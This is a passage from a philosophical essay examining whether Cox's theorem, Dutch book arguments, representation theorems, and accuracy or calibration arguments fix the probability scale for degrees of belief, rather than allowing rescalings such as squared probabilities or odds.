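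What counts as a case depends on all the information, including parts that look irrelevant. Joseph Bertrand's puzzle has three boxes with two drawers each. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has one of each. Someone opens the first drawer of the second box and finds gold. If the second box has two gold coins, the other boxes can be filled in four ways, because the mixed box can be in either place with its coins in either order. If the second box is the mixed one, the other boxes can be filled in only two ways. The other drawer has gold in four of the six cases, so the probability is 2/3. Considering the second box alone, there seem to be only two cases, with gold in the other drawer in one of them.

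An obvious objection is that people seldom treat all cases as equal. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct a logic of confirmation, rejected equal weights because they would make it impossible to learn from experience. The probability that the next object has some property would stay at 1/2 no matter how many earlier objects had it. Van Horn replies that Carnap left background information out of the calculation. One can describe a coin that favours heads by two to one by giving it three hidden states, two of which lead to heads. If X includes a range of such hypotheses, past tosses do change the probability that the next toss lands heads. But this works only if people can express everything they know as propositions, and Van Horn leaves open whether they always can.

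The theorem yields definite numbers, but none of its premises sets the scale. The fraction 2/3 identifies a degree of plausibility by its place in the order, and (2/3)² would identify it equally well. A person who gives every proposition the square of its ratio of cases meets all four requirements. So does a person who leaves ratios up to 1/2 unchanged and adds 1 to every larger ratio. This second person's values don't even have a rescaling in the sense of Cox's theorem. The rescaling function g would have to be continuous and strictly increasing, but continuity would force it to equal 1/2 at both ends of the gap between 1/2 and 3/2.

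## Whether betting and choice single out the probability scale

Cox's premises leave open which scale to use for belief, but people's bets and choices might settle it. Suppose that giving heads a value of 1/4 commits a person to selling a bet on heads for a quarter of the prize. Anyone who squared their probabilities would then lose money.

### A Dutch book against squared probabilities

A bet on a proposition pays a prize if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

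Suppose a person assigns 0.25 each to heads and tails, the squares of their probabilities, and treats these numbers as fair prices. They will buy or sell a bet on either outcome, with a prize of 1, for 0.25. A bookmaker buys one bet on each outcome from them.

| Result | Received for the two bets | Paid out | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The same thing happens with a die. The bookmaker buys separate bets on "one" and "two" from the person for 1/36 each and sells the person a combined bet on "one or two" for 1/9. If the combined bet wins, the person owes the same amount on one of the separate bets, so the person loses the difference in price, 1/18, on every roll.

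The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that if a set of prices violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

Now suppose the person keeps the same belief values but charges the square root of each. They sell the bets on heads and tails for 0.5 each, collect 1, pay out 1 and lose nothing. On the die, they charge 1/6 for "one", 1/6 for "two" and 1/3 for "one or two". All their prices are probabilities, so by the converse theorem no finite set of bets can guarantee them a loss.

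People who think in odds already make a conversion like this. For a fair coin, the odds of heads and the odds of tails are both 1, so anyone who used odds as prices would pay 2 for a pair of bets on heads and tails that returns 1. A bookmaker who quotes odds of 1 ("evens") instead charges half of the total payout.

The Dutch book theorem is about prices. Deriving probabilism from it requires the further premise that a person's belief value for a proposition is the price they consider fair, and this premise is not neutral between scales.

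Deriving the premise from expected value assumes a large part of what the argument is supposed to prove. A bet on A at price q gains 1 − q if A is true and loses q if A is false. If belief in A is x, the usual formula weights the gain by x and the loss by 1 − x, and the two balance when q = x. This treats 1 − x as the person's belief in not-A, which is correct only if their values for A and not-A add up to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden drew attention to this assumption.

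The person with squared probabilities gives tails 0.25, not 0.75. If they weight the loss by 0.25, the fair price for a bet on heads is 0.5, which is safe. But the same method fails for a die. The weights for and against one face are 1/36 and 25/36, which give a price of 1/26. Selling a bet on each of the six faces would then bring in 6/26 and pay out 1. To be safe on every bet, the person has to take square roots of the weights.

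### Whether degrees of belief are prices

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti fixed the scale by definition, identifying degrees of belief with betting prices. On his view, someone who would pay 0.5 for a bet on heads has a degree of belief of 0.5 in heads, whatever number they write down.

Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay originated the argument, assumed that under ideal conditions people's preferences reveal their degrees of belief. He thought that someone who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were described. Brad Armendt calls this a "divided-mind" inconsistency. The person who sells the bets on heads and tails at 0.25 each values the pair at only 0.5, even though the pair is certain to return 1.

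Colin Howson and Peter Urbach weakened the link between belief and betting by tying a degree of belief to the bets a person regards as fair, whether or not they would accept them. David Christensen weakened it further by claiming only that beliefs "sanction" bets as fair, and he later limited this claim to simple agents who care only about money. But Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, also acknowledges that the argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly a matter of rational belief.

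The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises objections to all these versions:

- A person can have degrees of belief without having any concept of a fair bet.
- Someone may know that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which. They could reasonably be half confident of it while knowing that half the prize is not a fair price. If someone forced them to name a price, they might do better to name 0 or 1, because 1/2 guarantees a loss to an opponent who knows the answer.
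- Two bets can each be acceptable when the pair is not. A person with four dollars who needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either bet but not on both. The argument for additivity needs the pair to be acceptable.

It is also unclear why a merely possible loss should matter, since the person can refuse to bet. Alan Hájek points out that the prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain, which he calls a "Czech book". The person who prices heads and tails at 0.25 each could buy both bets for 0.5 and collect 1. Hájek responds by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, which he shows is enough to stop the arguments from sure loss and sure gain from cancelling out.

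Defenders now mostly treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistent evaluations, so it does not matter whether anyone places the bets. This version of the argument seems better. But the evaluations are inconsistent only if the person uses belief values directly as prices for bets. The person who instead prices each bet at the square root of its belief value values the pair of bets on heads and tails at exactly 1. Someone can therefore accept that beliefs must guide betting and still have no reason yet to rule out such a conversion.

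### Beliefs that lose on every scale

Betting arguments count against people whose beliefs no rescaling can turn into probabilities. Someone who gives 1/2 to every uncertain proposition about a three-horse race would have to charge the same price for a bet on any of them. No single price for all these bets obeys the probability axioms, so a bookmaker can exploit the person whatever price they choose.

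Halpern's twelve-point example is open to a Dutch book too, if we allow conditional bets, in which the bookmaker refunds the price when the supposition turns out to be false. Nearly all the weight in the example lies on the last three points. The person therefore prices w₁₀ at about (3 − δ)/19 and "w₁₀ or w₁₁" at about 5/19, but prices w₁₀ at 3/5 on the supposition of "w₁₀ or w₁₁". They make three trades:

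1. They buy the conditional bet for 3/5.
2. They buy a bet with a prize of 3/5 on "w₁₀ or w₁₁", for about 3/19.
3. They sell a bet on w₁₀ for about (3 − δ)/19.

If w₁₀ occurs, the conditional bet pays 1, which they owe on the bet they sold, and the other bet pays 3/5. If w₁₁ occurs, only that other bet pays, again 3/5. If neither occurs, they get a refund of 3/5. In every case they receive 3/5, having spent 3/5 plus about δ/19.

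Changing the scale would not help them, because no one-to-one function makes these beliefs obey the product rule. They could avoid the betting argument only by charging the same price for some propositions that they do not find equally credible. So the betting argument can rule out beliefs that Cox's two conditions allow, without first settling which scale is correct.

### Leonard and Maurice

Representation theorems start from choices in general instead of bets for money. An act's outcome depends on which event occurs, and a utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all the events, of each event's probability times the utility of the outcome it leads to.

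A typical theorem says that if a person's preferences between acts meet certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function p that can be paired with a utility function u so that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires that a person who prefers act A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind, which applies to infinitely many possible states, and others have since proved similar results for finitely many.

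Unlike Cox's theorem, these theorems single out one probability function p, with no freedom to rescale it, but only if the person ranks acts by expected utility. Zynda (2000) makes this point in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* with two people, Leonard and Maurice, who have exactly the same preferences. Leonard has degrees of belief p and maximises expected utility, while Maurice has degrees of "believability", b = 9p + 1.

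| Event | Leonard's p | Maurice's b |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible result | 0 | 1 |
| The die shows one | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| It shows one or two | 1/3 | 4 |
| It shows an even number | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| It shows three or more | 2/3 | 7 |
| It shows some number from one to six | 1 | 10 |

Maurice's values are not additive. The values of "one" and "two" sum to 5, but the value of "one or two" is 4. To get the right result, he has to subtract 1 whenever he adds the values of two incompatible propositions.

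The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks why it would be irrational to believe a proposition to degree 7, and says this is hard to answer without knowing what such a belief would mean. We do know in Maurice's case, because he believes to degree 7 that the die will show three or more and acts on this belief exactly as Leonard acts on a probability of 2/3. The book suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is a convention for representing belief, not a norm of rationality.

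Maurice cannot use Leonard's decision rule. Suppose an act gives a utility of 1 whatever the die shows. Leonard's rule would value it at 10 × 1 = 10 if Maurice treated the roll as one event, but at 6 × 2.5 = 15 if he treated it as six events, one for each face. Maurice's own rule is to multiply the utility for each event by b − 1 and add up the results. This gives 9 for the act however he divides up the events, because b − 1 is always 9p. His total for any act is nine times Leonard's, so the two always rank acts in the same order.

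### Multiplying instead of adding

The relation between the two belief scales can be nonlinear. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes a version in which belief is 10^p, so that impossibility has the value 1 and certainty has the value 10. The value of "one or two" is then the product of the values of "one" and "two", which is 1.468 × 1.468, or about 2.154 (10^(1/3)). The decision rule raises the belief value of each event to the power of the utility and multiplies the results.

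For example, let one act have a utility of 3 if the die shows one or two, and 1.5 otherwise. The belief values for these two outcomes are about 2.154 and 4.642. Since 2.154³ and 4.642^1.5 are both about 10, the value of the act is their product, 100. Leonard's expected utility for the same act is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 2, and 100 is 10². The next table compares this act with another, which has a utility of 4 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd.

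| Decision rule | One or two: 3; otherwise: 1.5 | Even: 4; odd: −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leonard's, with p | 2 | 1.5 |
| Maurice's, with 9p + 1 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Multiplicative, with 10^p | 100 | about 31.6 |

All three rules rank the first act higher. They also give the same ranking for every other pair of acts, because the multiplicative value is always 10 raised to the power of Leonard's expected utility, and so rises whenever expected utility does.

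Any one-to-one change of scale has a matching decision rule, which converts each belief value back to a probability and then calculates expected utility as usual. Someone whose belief values are squared probabilities multiplies each outcome's utility by the square root of its belief value and adds the results. If utility is proportional to money, this rule sets the price of a bet at the square root of the belief value. The person who avoided the Dutch book was therefore using the decision rule that matches their scale.

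A person's preferences may not even determine which events they consider more likely. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 1/4 and tails 3/4, but every outcome matters twice as much to them as usual if the coin lands heads, and two thirds as much if it lands tails. Since 1/4 × 2 and 3/4 × 2/3 are both 1/2, they make the same choices as someone who thinks the coin is fair. No rescaling turns one set of beliefs into the other, because only the second person finds heads and tails equally credible. The standard theorems rule this out by assuming that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

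Zynda concludes that being representable as having subjective probabilities is not necessarily the same as having them. He allows that a representation theorem could still support probabilism in one of three ways. One could deny that talk of degrees of belief describes anything real, or hold that only comparisons between beliefs are real. Otherwise one would need a further reason, such as simplicity, for thinking that p is the true description and b is not. (It is a separate question whether Leonard and Maurice have different credences at all.)

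### Meacham and Weisberg's objection

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems cannot justify probabilism. The usual argument is that people's preferences ought to meet the theorems' conditions, that anyone whose preferences meet them can be represented as an expected utility maximiser with probabilistic beliefs, and that people therefore ought to have probabilistic beliefs. As it stands, this argument is invalid, because a person can be represented as having probabilistic beliefs without actually having them.

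They illustrate the gap with a story about Sherlock Holmes. A blow to the head gives Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain action will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

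The argument needs another premise, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy: if a unique p and u represent a person's preferences in this way, then p and u describe the person's actual degrees of belief and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is unjustified if it is an empirical claim, and makes the conclusion uninteresting if it is not.

As an empirical claim, it applies only to people whose preferences meet the conditions, and no such person is known. Real preferences regularly violate them. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's experiments on preference reversals suggest that people habitually violate transitivity as well. Even if someone's preferences did meet the conditions, many different psychologies could produce them, and there is no evidence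 about which one that person would have.

If Representation Accuracy is instead true by definition, then anyone who has "degrees of belief" in the defined sense already obeys the probability axioms, and anyone who violates the conditions on preferences has no degrees of belief to criticise. Telling people to have probabilistic beliefs would be pointless. The weaker conclusion that people should act as if their beliefs were probabilities does not help, because it means only that their preferences should meet the conditions, which the argument assumed at the start.

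Christensen tried to replace Representation Accuracy with the norm that someone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize if B is true to the same prize if A is true. He argued that only probabilistic beliefs would then fit the preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply with the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, which is the odds minus 1. It assigns −1 to impossibility, 0 to a fair coin landing heads and infinity to certainty. It ranks propositions just as p does, so it satisfies Christensen's norm, but it violates every probability axiom.

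*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the best reply to this counterexample. Credences are not numbers, so they cannot literally obey the probability axioms. Probabilism should mean that rational credences have a structure that some probability function accurately represents, and it can be true even if other functions represent them equally well. Hájek objected that a non-additive function is by definition not a probability function. That is correct, but it counts against Maurice's numbers only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on his credences.

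This reply rescues a version of Christensen's argument, provided that equal confidence also goes with indifference between the prizes. The person's belief values must then rank propositions in the same order as p, so some strictly increasing function turns them into p. But this, like Cox's, is a conclusion about rescaling. The reply also does not help with Holmes, whose preferences do not match his beliefs at all. One could insist that nobody's choices can fail to match their beliefs in this way, but Meacham and Weisberg would rightly count that as another assumption that needs support.

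Others have tried to improve the theorems themselves. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, proves one with weaker assumptions about rationality that can be used to measure the subjective probabilities of partly irrational people. This answers part of the complaint that real people violate the conditions, but it cannot distinguish Leonard from Maurice, because their preferences are identical. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* seeks a theorem that would guarantee that p represents the person's confidence, which the standard theorems do not.

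### What Cox would give up

A supporter of Cox could accept that belief values are fair prices and use that to choose the probability scale. But most of Cox's theorem would then be unnecessary, because the Dutch book argument would establish the rules of probability without Cox's premises. Ordinary bets require the prices to be additive, and conditional bets require them to obey the product rule. Neither argument assumes that F and S exist, that they are continuous or that belief values are dense, and both work even for someone whose only beliefs are about a single die.

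The theorem would also no longer be independent of money and desire, because every version of the betting argument adds an assumption about what a person values. When that assumption fails, a person's fair price for a bet can differ from their degree of belief. In the coin example with unequal utilities, the fair price for a bet on heads is 1/2, although the person's degree of belief is 1/4.

Cox's example from number theory fits especially badly with betting. Hardy judged from tables that the number of cubes needed was probably not six, and Cox chose the example because he thought this uncertainty was reasonable. But whether the number is six is a matter of mathematical necessity, so a bet on it at any price strictly between 0 and the full prize is certain to lose for one side. If a rational person must avoid every such bet, Hardy should have been completely certain one way or the other,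 though he had no proof. Cox's own system has a similar problem if "logically equivalent" covers equivalences that nobody has proved.

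## Whether accuracy and calibration single out the probability scale

A degree of belief can be more or less accurate whether or not anyone bets on it. On a wet day, someone who was almost sure of rain was closer to the truth than someone who doubted it. If beliefs that violate the probability axioms are always further from the truth than they need to be, we have an argument for probabilism that does not depend on money or desire. The argument would also seem to single out the probability scale, because squared probabilities violate the axioms.

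### Joyce's argument with squared error

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) compares degrees of belief to estimates. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in ten attempts is either right or wrong, but an estimate is judged by how close it is to the actual number. An estimate of 3.27 hits can therefore be good even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce codes truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and treats a person's degree of belief in a proposition as their estimate of its truth value.

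Squaring the error is one way to measure how far an estimate is from the truth. Suppose a person gives 0.25 to heads and 0.25 to tails. If the coin lands heads, their penalty is (1 − 0.25)² for heads plus 0.25² for tails, or 0.625 in total, and the total is the same if it lands tails. Giving 0.5 to each has a penalty of 0.5 either way, so it would have been more accurate however the coin landed.

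This works for any proposition A. Let x be belief in A and y be belief in not-A, and let d be half the amount by which x + y exceeds 1. Subtracting d from both values makes them add to 1, and it lowers the total penalty by 2d² whether A is true or false. In the example d is −0.25, so the penalty falls by 0.125. When x + y is already 1, any change that lowers the penalty if A is true raises it if A is false, and vice versa.

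One set of beliefs dominates another if its penalty is lower however the world turns out. De Finetti had already proved that, with squared error, every set of values that violates the axioms is dominated by some probability function. In his game, a miser reports numbers and loses money according to a penalty. De Finetti could choose any penalty, since a miser wants to keep the money. Joyce's argument involves no money, so his penalty must measure distance from the truth, or nobody would have a reason to minimise it.

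### Scoring the square roots instead

We can also take the square root of each belief value before squaring the error. The penalty for a value of x is then (1 − √x)² if the proposition is true and x if it is false.

| Values for heads and tails | Squared error of the values | Squared error of their square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.586 |

With the new penalty, 0.25 and 0.25 dominate 0.5 and 0.5. The person who squares their probabilities is no longer at a disadvantage, because their penalty equals the squared-error penalty for the original probabilities. The new penalty also fits the basic idea of accuracy, since it always falls when belief in a truth rises and rises when belief in a falsehood rises.

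Joyce's 1998 theorem excludes this penalty because it requires a measure of inaccuracy to meet six conditions:

1. It is continuous and never negative, and it grows without limit as a belief value moves away from the truth.
2. It depends only on the belief values and on which propositions are true.
3. Moving one belief closer to the truth, and leaving the others alone, makes the whole set more accurate.
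4. Only the distance between each belief value and the number for truth or falsehood matters.
5. If two different sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate.
6. If two sets are equally inaccurate, moving some fraction of the way from the first to the second has the same effect on accuracy as moving that fraction from the second to the first.

The fourth condition favors some scales over others. It requires equal penalties for a value of 0.25 for a falsehood and 0.75 for a truth, because each is 0.25 away from the correct value. The square-root score gives a penalty of 0.25 for the first and about 0.018 for the second. This difference is reasonable for a person who records the squares of probabilities, because they use 0.25 to record a probability of 0.5 and 0.75 to record a probability of about 0.87.

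In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce (2009) conceded that not all of these conditions were well justified, and proved a theorem with weaker ones. The theorem applies to a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. It requires penalties that are finite, continuous and lower for values closer to the truth. It also requires that no other set of values does at least as well as a given probability function in every possible case. Under these weaker conditions, every set of values that violates the axioms is dominated by some probability function. The square-root score meets all of the conditions except the last, because 0.25 and 0.25 dominate 0.5 and 0.5.

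Joyce defends the last condition by appealing to objective chances. A person could have evidence that the chances match any given probability function, and someone who knows only that the chance of heads is 1/2 should believe in heads to degree 1/2. A measure of accuracy should not rule out such beliefs in advance. But a person who uses the squared scale also responds correctly to a chance of 1/2, and records the response as 0.25. So the defence works only if we already assume that degrees of belief and chances are on the same scale.

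Joyce also argues that rational people should not expect some other set of beliefs to be more accurate than their own. This leads to strictly proper scores, under which someone whose probability for a proposition is p expects only the value p to get the lowest penalty. Squared error is strictly proper, but the square-root score is not, because the best value under it is p², which a person on the squared scale already has. If that person uses the decision rule that matches their scale, they too expect their own values to do best.

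Several philosophers have made the related complaint that these conditions favour probability from the start. Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, points out that statisticians designed strictly proper scores to give people whose beliefs are already probabilities a reason to report them honestly. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew ask why only probability functions should have a guarantee against being dominated. Alexander Pruss imagines a non-probabilist whose method for making decisions with inconsistent credences avoids all Dutch books. He argues that such a person has several plausible replies, and that the accuracy arguments give some evidence for probabilism "but not very much".

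Aaron Bronfman raised a different problem, that two reasonable scores might both count a person's beliefs as defective but recommend different replacements, each worse than the original by the other score. Joyce answers that this does not matter if only one score is correct in any given context, even if nobody knows which. That is a fair answer, but it makes the choice of score crucial, and the square-root score is the correct one for values that record squared probabilities.

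The choice of score depends on the premise that a person's degree of belief in a proposition is their best estimate of its truth-value, which Joyce calls the Alethic Principle. Dupré and Tipler use almost the same premise to set their scale. Joyce's theorems can show that estimates of truth-values should be probabilities, but not that people must record their beliefs as estimates.

### Coding truth as 1 and falsehood as 0

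The numbers used to represent truth and falsehood are a choice. Howson (2015) argues in *What probability probably isn't* that the accuracy argument depends on an implausible assumption for which there is no evidence. Joyce took him to mean the assumption that truth has the value 1 and falsehood the value 0.

Zynda's Maurice, for example, has belief values of 9p + 1, so he gives 5.5 each to heads and tails, while Leonard gives 0.5 to each.

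| Coding | Leonard's squared error | Maurice's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is 1, falsehood is 0 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Truth is 10, falsehood is 1 | 90.5 | 40.5 |

With the second coding, the undominated values are Maurice's, and they are not additive. An appeal to closeness alone therefore cannot show that belief values must be additive.

Joyce replied in the same year that Howson had misunderstood how we measure degrees of confidence. He restated the argument so that it does not depend on the coding, and restated the laws of probability so that they do not depend on it either. In 2009 Joyce had already called the numbers 1 and 0 a pure convention and given the addition law in the form

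b(X or Y) + b(X and Y) = b(X) + b(Y),

together with the requirements that certainty has a higher value than impossibility and that every other value lies between them or equals one of them. Maurice obeys this law. His values for "one" and "two" on a die add up to 5, and so do his values for "one or two", which is 4, and for the impossible "one and two", which is 1. The usual law omits the impossible proposition because its value is normally 0.

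One can adjust the penalty in the same way, by measuring how far each belief lies along the line from falsehood to truth. A belief of 5.5 on Maurice's scale and one of 0.5 on Leonard's are both halfway, so the two men are equally accurate.

This answers Howson's objection only as far as it concerns how truth and falsehood are coded as numbers. Converting between Leonard's scale and Maurice's is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it makes sense to say that the two men are equally accurate. But the reply does not extend to squared probabilities, which already give 1 to certainty and 0 to impossibility, so recoding truth and falsehood makes no difference to them. They violate even the restated addition law, since 1/36 + 1/36 is not 1/9 + 0. The choice between probabilities and their squares depends on how to space the values between 0 and 1, and Joyce's restated law requires the spacing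 that probability has.

Fitelson raises a broader version of the worry in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*. He adapts David Miller's argument that the quantities we choose to describe a situation can affect which of two sets of numerical predictions is more accurate. Fitelson suggests that this is a potential problem for Joyce, because Joyce treats credences, too, as estimates of numerical quantities.

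### Lindley's transformation

The statistician Dennis Lindley allowed for other spacings in a theorem of 1982. He did not assume that the score is squared error or that it is strictly proper. As Joyce presents the theorem, the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties for each proposition, which change smoothly. For simplicity, suppose that every proposition has the same penalties. Let f(x,1) be the penalty for a value of x when the proposition is true, and f(x,0) the penalty when it is false. Write f' for the rate at which each changes as x rises, so f'(x,1) is negative and f'(x,0) is positive. Lindley's transformation is

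p = f'(x,0)/(f'(x,0) − f'(x,1)).

According to the theorem, if these values of p violate the probability axioms, some other set of belief values is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some.

We can see where the formula comes from by looking at A and not-A, with values x and y. Suppose the person changes these by tiny amounts dx and dy. If A is true, the total penalty changes by

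f'(x,1)dx + f'(y,0)dy,

and if A is false, it changes by

f'(x,0)dx + f'(y,1)dy.

Normally one can choose dx and dy to make both of these negative, because there are two quantities to adjust and two sums to control. The person could then have been more accurate whatever happened. This is impossible only if each sum is a fixed multiple of the other, which requires

f'(x,1) × f'(y,1) = f'(x,0) × f'(y,0).

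Let p be the transformed value of x and q that of y. From the definition, f'(x,0)/f'(x,1) is −p/(1 − p), and the same holds for y and q. Dividing the right-hand side of the condition by the left therefore gives

p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q) = 1,

and so p + q = 1. A similar argument with A, B and "A or B", where A and B are incompatible, shows that the transformed values add.

For squared error, f'(x,0) is 2x and f'(x,1) is −2(1 − x), so p = x. In this case the belief values themselves have to be probabilities, and the same is true of every strictly proper score. For the square-root score, f'(x,0) is 1 and f'(x,1) is 1 − 1/√x, so

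p = 1/(1 − 1 + 1/√x) = √x.

So beliefs of 0.25 in heads and in tails become 0.5 each, which add up to 1. (Strictly, this score breaks Lindley's smoothness requirement at x = 0, where the penalty for disbelieving a truth changes infinitely fast. The result still holds, because the score is just squared error applied to √x.)

Lindley also proved a converse. If different values of x always give different values of p, nothing dominates a set of beliefs whose transformed values are probabilities. Squared probabilities are therefore acceptable when the square-root score measures accuracy. Like Cox, Lindley concludes that some change of scale turns the person's values into probabilities, but he derives that change from the score rather than from the rules for "and" and "not".

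Joyce reports that Lieb and colleagues, who proved a similar theorem for strictly proper scores, thought the transformation "clouds the significance of Lindley's theorem". Joyce found this odd, since the transformation changes nothing when the score is strictly proper. But leaving the transformation out hides how much of the conclusion comes from assuming a strictly proper score.

The transformation also helps with Norton's main example. Norton replaces the exponent 2 in squared error with other numbers and finds that only 2 leads to probabilities. Even 1.99 and 2.01 don't. The next table applies his formula to a person who gives the same value to each face of a die and wants the lowest penalty whichever face comes up.

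| Exponent | Best value for each face | Sum over six faces | Lindley's p for each face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/26 | about 0.23 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | about 0.31 | about 1.85 | 1/6 |

The last column is the same in every row. For any exponent above 1, accuracy requires beliefs that are isomorphic to a probability with respect to addition, and the exponent determines only the scale. This counts against Norton's conclusion that accuracy alone establishes very little.

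Even this fails with an exponent of 1, where the penalty is the absolute error. Giving 1/6 to each face has a total penalty of 5/3, while giving 0 to each has a penalty of only 1. Joyce thinks this discredits the score, since it favors being certain that no face will come up, although one must. Norton answers that 0 need not mean certainty of falsehood. In Shafer's theory of evidence, for instance, someone completely ignorant gives 0 to every outcome. Lindley's theorem does not apply because it requires p to approach 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale, and with absolute error p is always 1/2.

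Some beliefs also fail on every score Lindley allows, if the same score applies to all propositions. Someone who gives 1/2 to every uncertain proposition about a three-horse race must have the same p for all six, and no single value of p satisfies the probability axioms. With squared error, the total penalty for the six propositions is 3/2. Giving 1/3 to each horse and 2/3 to each pair lowers it to 4/3, whichever horse wins.

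### Calibration and a forecaster who writes squares

Roughly, a person is calibrated if their credence in claims of a certain type matches how often such claims are true (Mahtani 2014, *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*). For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 on certain days, it should rain on about 30 per cent of them. Frequencies add, so calibration looks like another way to fix the probability scale.

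Suppose a forecaster writes down the square of each probability, and that over 300 days the record is as follows.

| Number written for rain | Days | Days with rain | Frequency | Square root of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.81 | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Taken at face value, the forecaster's numbers are badly miscalibrated. But applying the rescaling g(x) = √x to them gives perfectly calibrated forecasts, and anyone could work out g from the forecaster's record.

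The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these two aspects of a forecast. Joyce explains that the average squared error is the sum of a calibration index, which averages the squared gaps between numbers and frequencies, and a discrimination index, which measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. This forecaster's average squared error is about 0.170, with 0.026 from calibration and 0.143 from discrimination. Taking square roots of the forecaster's numbers removes the calibration error and leaves the discrimination term unchanged, because the forecaster still groups the same days together.

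However, we cannot tell from the record for rain alone that the forecaster is using a different scale. Someone who writes ordinary probabilities but underestimates the chance of rain might also write 0.25 for days on which it rains half the time. To tell them apart, we can ask both for a number for dry weather on the same days. The one who underestimates rain writes 0.75, while the one who squares probabilities writes 0.25 again. They differ in how belief in a proposition relates to belief in its negation, which is what Cox's negation function describes.

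Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony tried to derive probabilism from calibration. Van Fraassen held that it should at least be possible to make a rational person's beliefs as well calibrated as we like by embedding them in larger and larger systems of beliefs. Joyce objects that van Fraassen can prove nothing from this without assuming that we can always add propositions with the same belief value as the original and any frequency of truth we choose. It is hard to see why rationality would require that.

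A simpler argument starts from the principle that if every proposition in a set has the value b, the person should expect a proportion b of them to be true. Exactly one of the two propositions "heads" and "tails" is true, so if they have equal values, each must have 0.5. But Joyce considers this principle too close to additivity to support additivity. He asks why a rational person could not believe a proposition and its negation to degree 0.45 each while knowing that exactly one of them is true. Similarly, a person who uses the squares of probabilities gives "heads" and "tails" 0.25 each, and still expects half of them to be true because that is what 0.25 means on their scale.

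Calibration is also a poor measure of accuracy. Joyce gives an example with four propositions, of which the first two are true. Someone who gives 1/2 to all four is perfectly calibrated, since half are true. Someone who gives them 1, 1, 1/10 and 0 is closer to the truth on every one, but has a worse calibration score because the only proposition given 1/10 is false.

Alan Hájek argues that calibration arguments share a flaw with Dutch book and accuracy arguments. Even if everyone who violates the probability axioms could be better calibrated by obeying them, it does not follow that they should, because people who obey the axioms might likewise be better calibrated by violating them. He argues that each of these arguments has a parallel argument for the opposite conclusion, so probabilists need a further reason to prefer their own.

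Such a case is easy to construct with Murphy's index. Suppose a person gives 0.9 to rain tomorrow and 0.1 to no rain. Their calibration score for these two propositions is 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it does not, where 0 is perfect. If they gave 0.49 to each, the score would be 0.0001 in either case, because exactly one of the two propositions will be true. The values 0.49 and 0.49 violate the axioms, yet they are better calibrated than 0.9 and 0.1 whether or not it rains.

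## Whether a rescaled function describes the same beliefs

Cox's theorem shows that some rescaling of a person's belief function is a probability, but not that the function itself is one. Betting and accuracy arguments don't establish this stronger claim, because a person who thinks in odds can avoid sure losses and be as accurate as anyone if they adjust how they set prices and score accuracy to fit. But probabilism may not need the stronger claim. If odds and probabilities are two ways of writing the same beliefs, like inches and metres for lengths, the theorem establishes all that probabilism requires. If they describe different states of mind, a person can meet all of Cox's premises and still have beliefs that are not probabilistic.

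Suppose Paula records her beliefs about a die as probabilities and Oscar records his as odds. Paula gives "one or two" the value 1/3 and Oscar gives it 1/2. They rank all propositions in the same order, whatever they suppose about the roll. (Plain odds stand in here for their arctangent, which is finite even for certainty.)

### Hájek's reply

In 2008 Alan Hájek considered the suggestion that Leonard's probabilities and Maurice's 9p + 1 are not rivals, and that choosing between them is a matter of convention. His "perhaps flat-footed reply" was that he understands probabilism as defined by Kolmogorov's axioms, which a non-additive function violates. The same reply applies to Oscar's odds. Hájek added that anyone who wants probabilism to cover transformed functions with transformed decision rules should state it in those terms.

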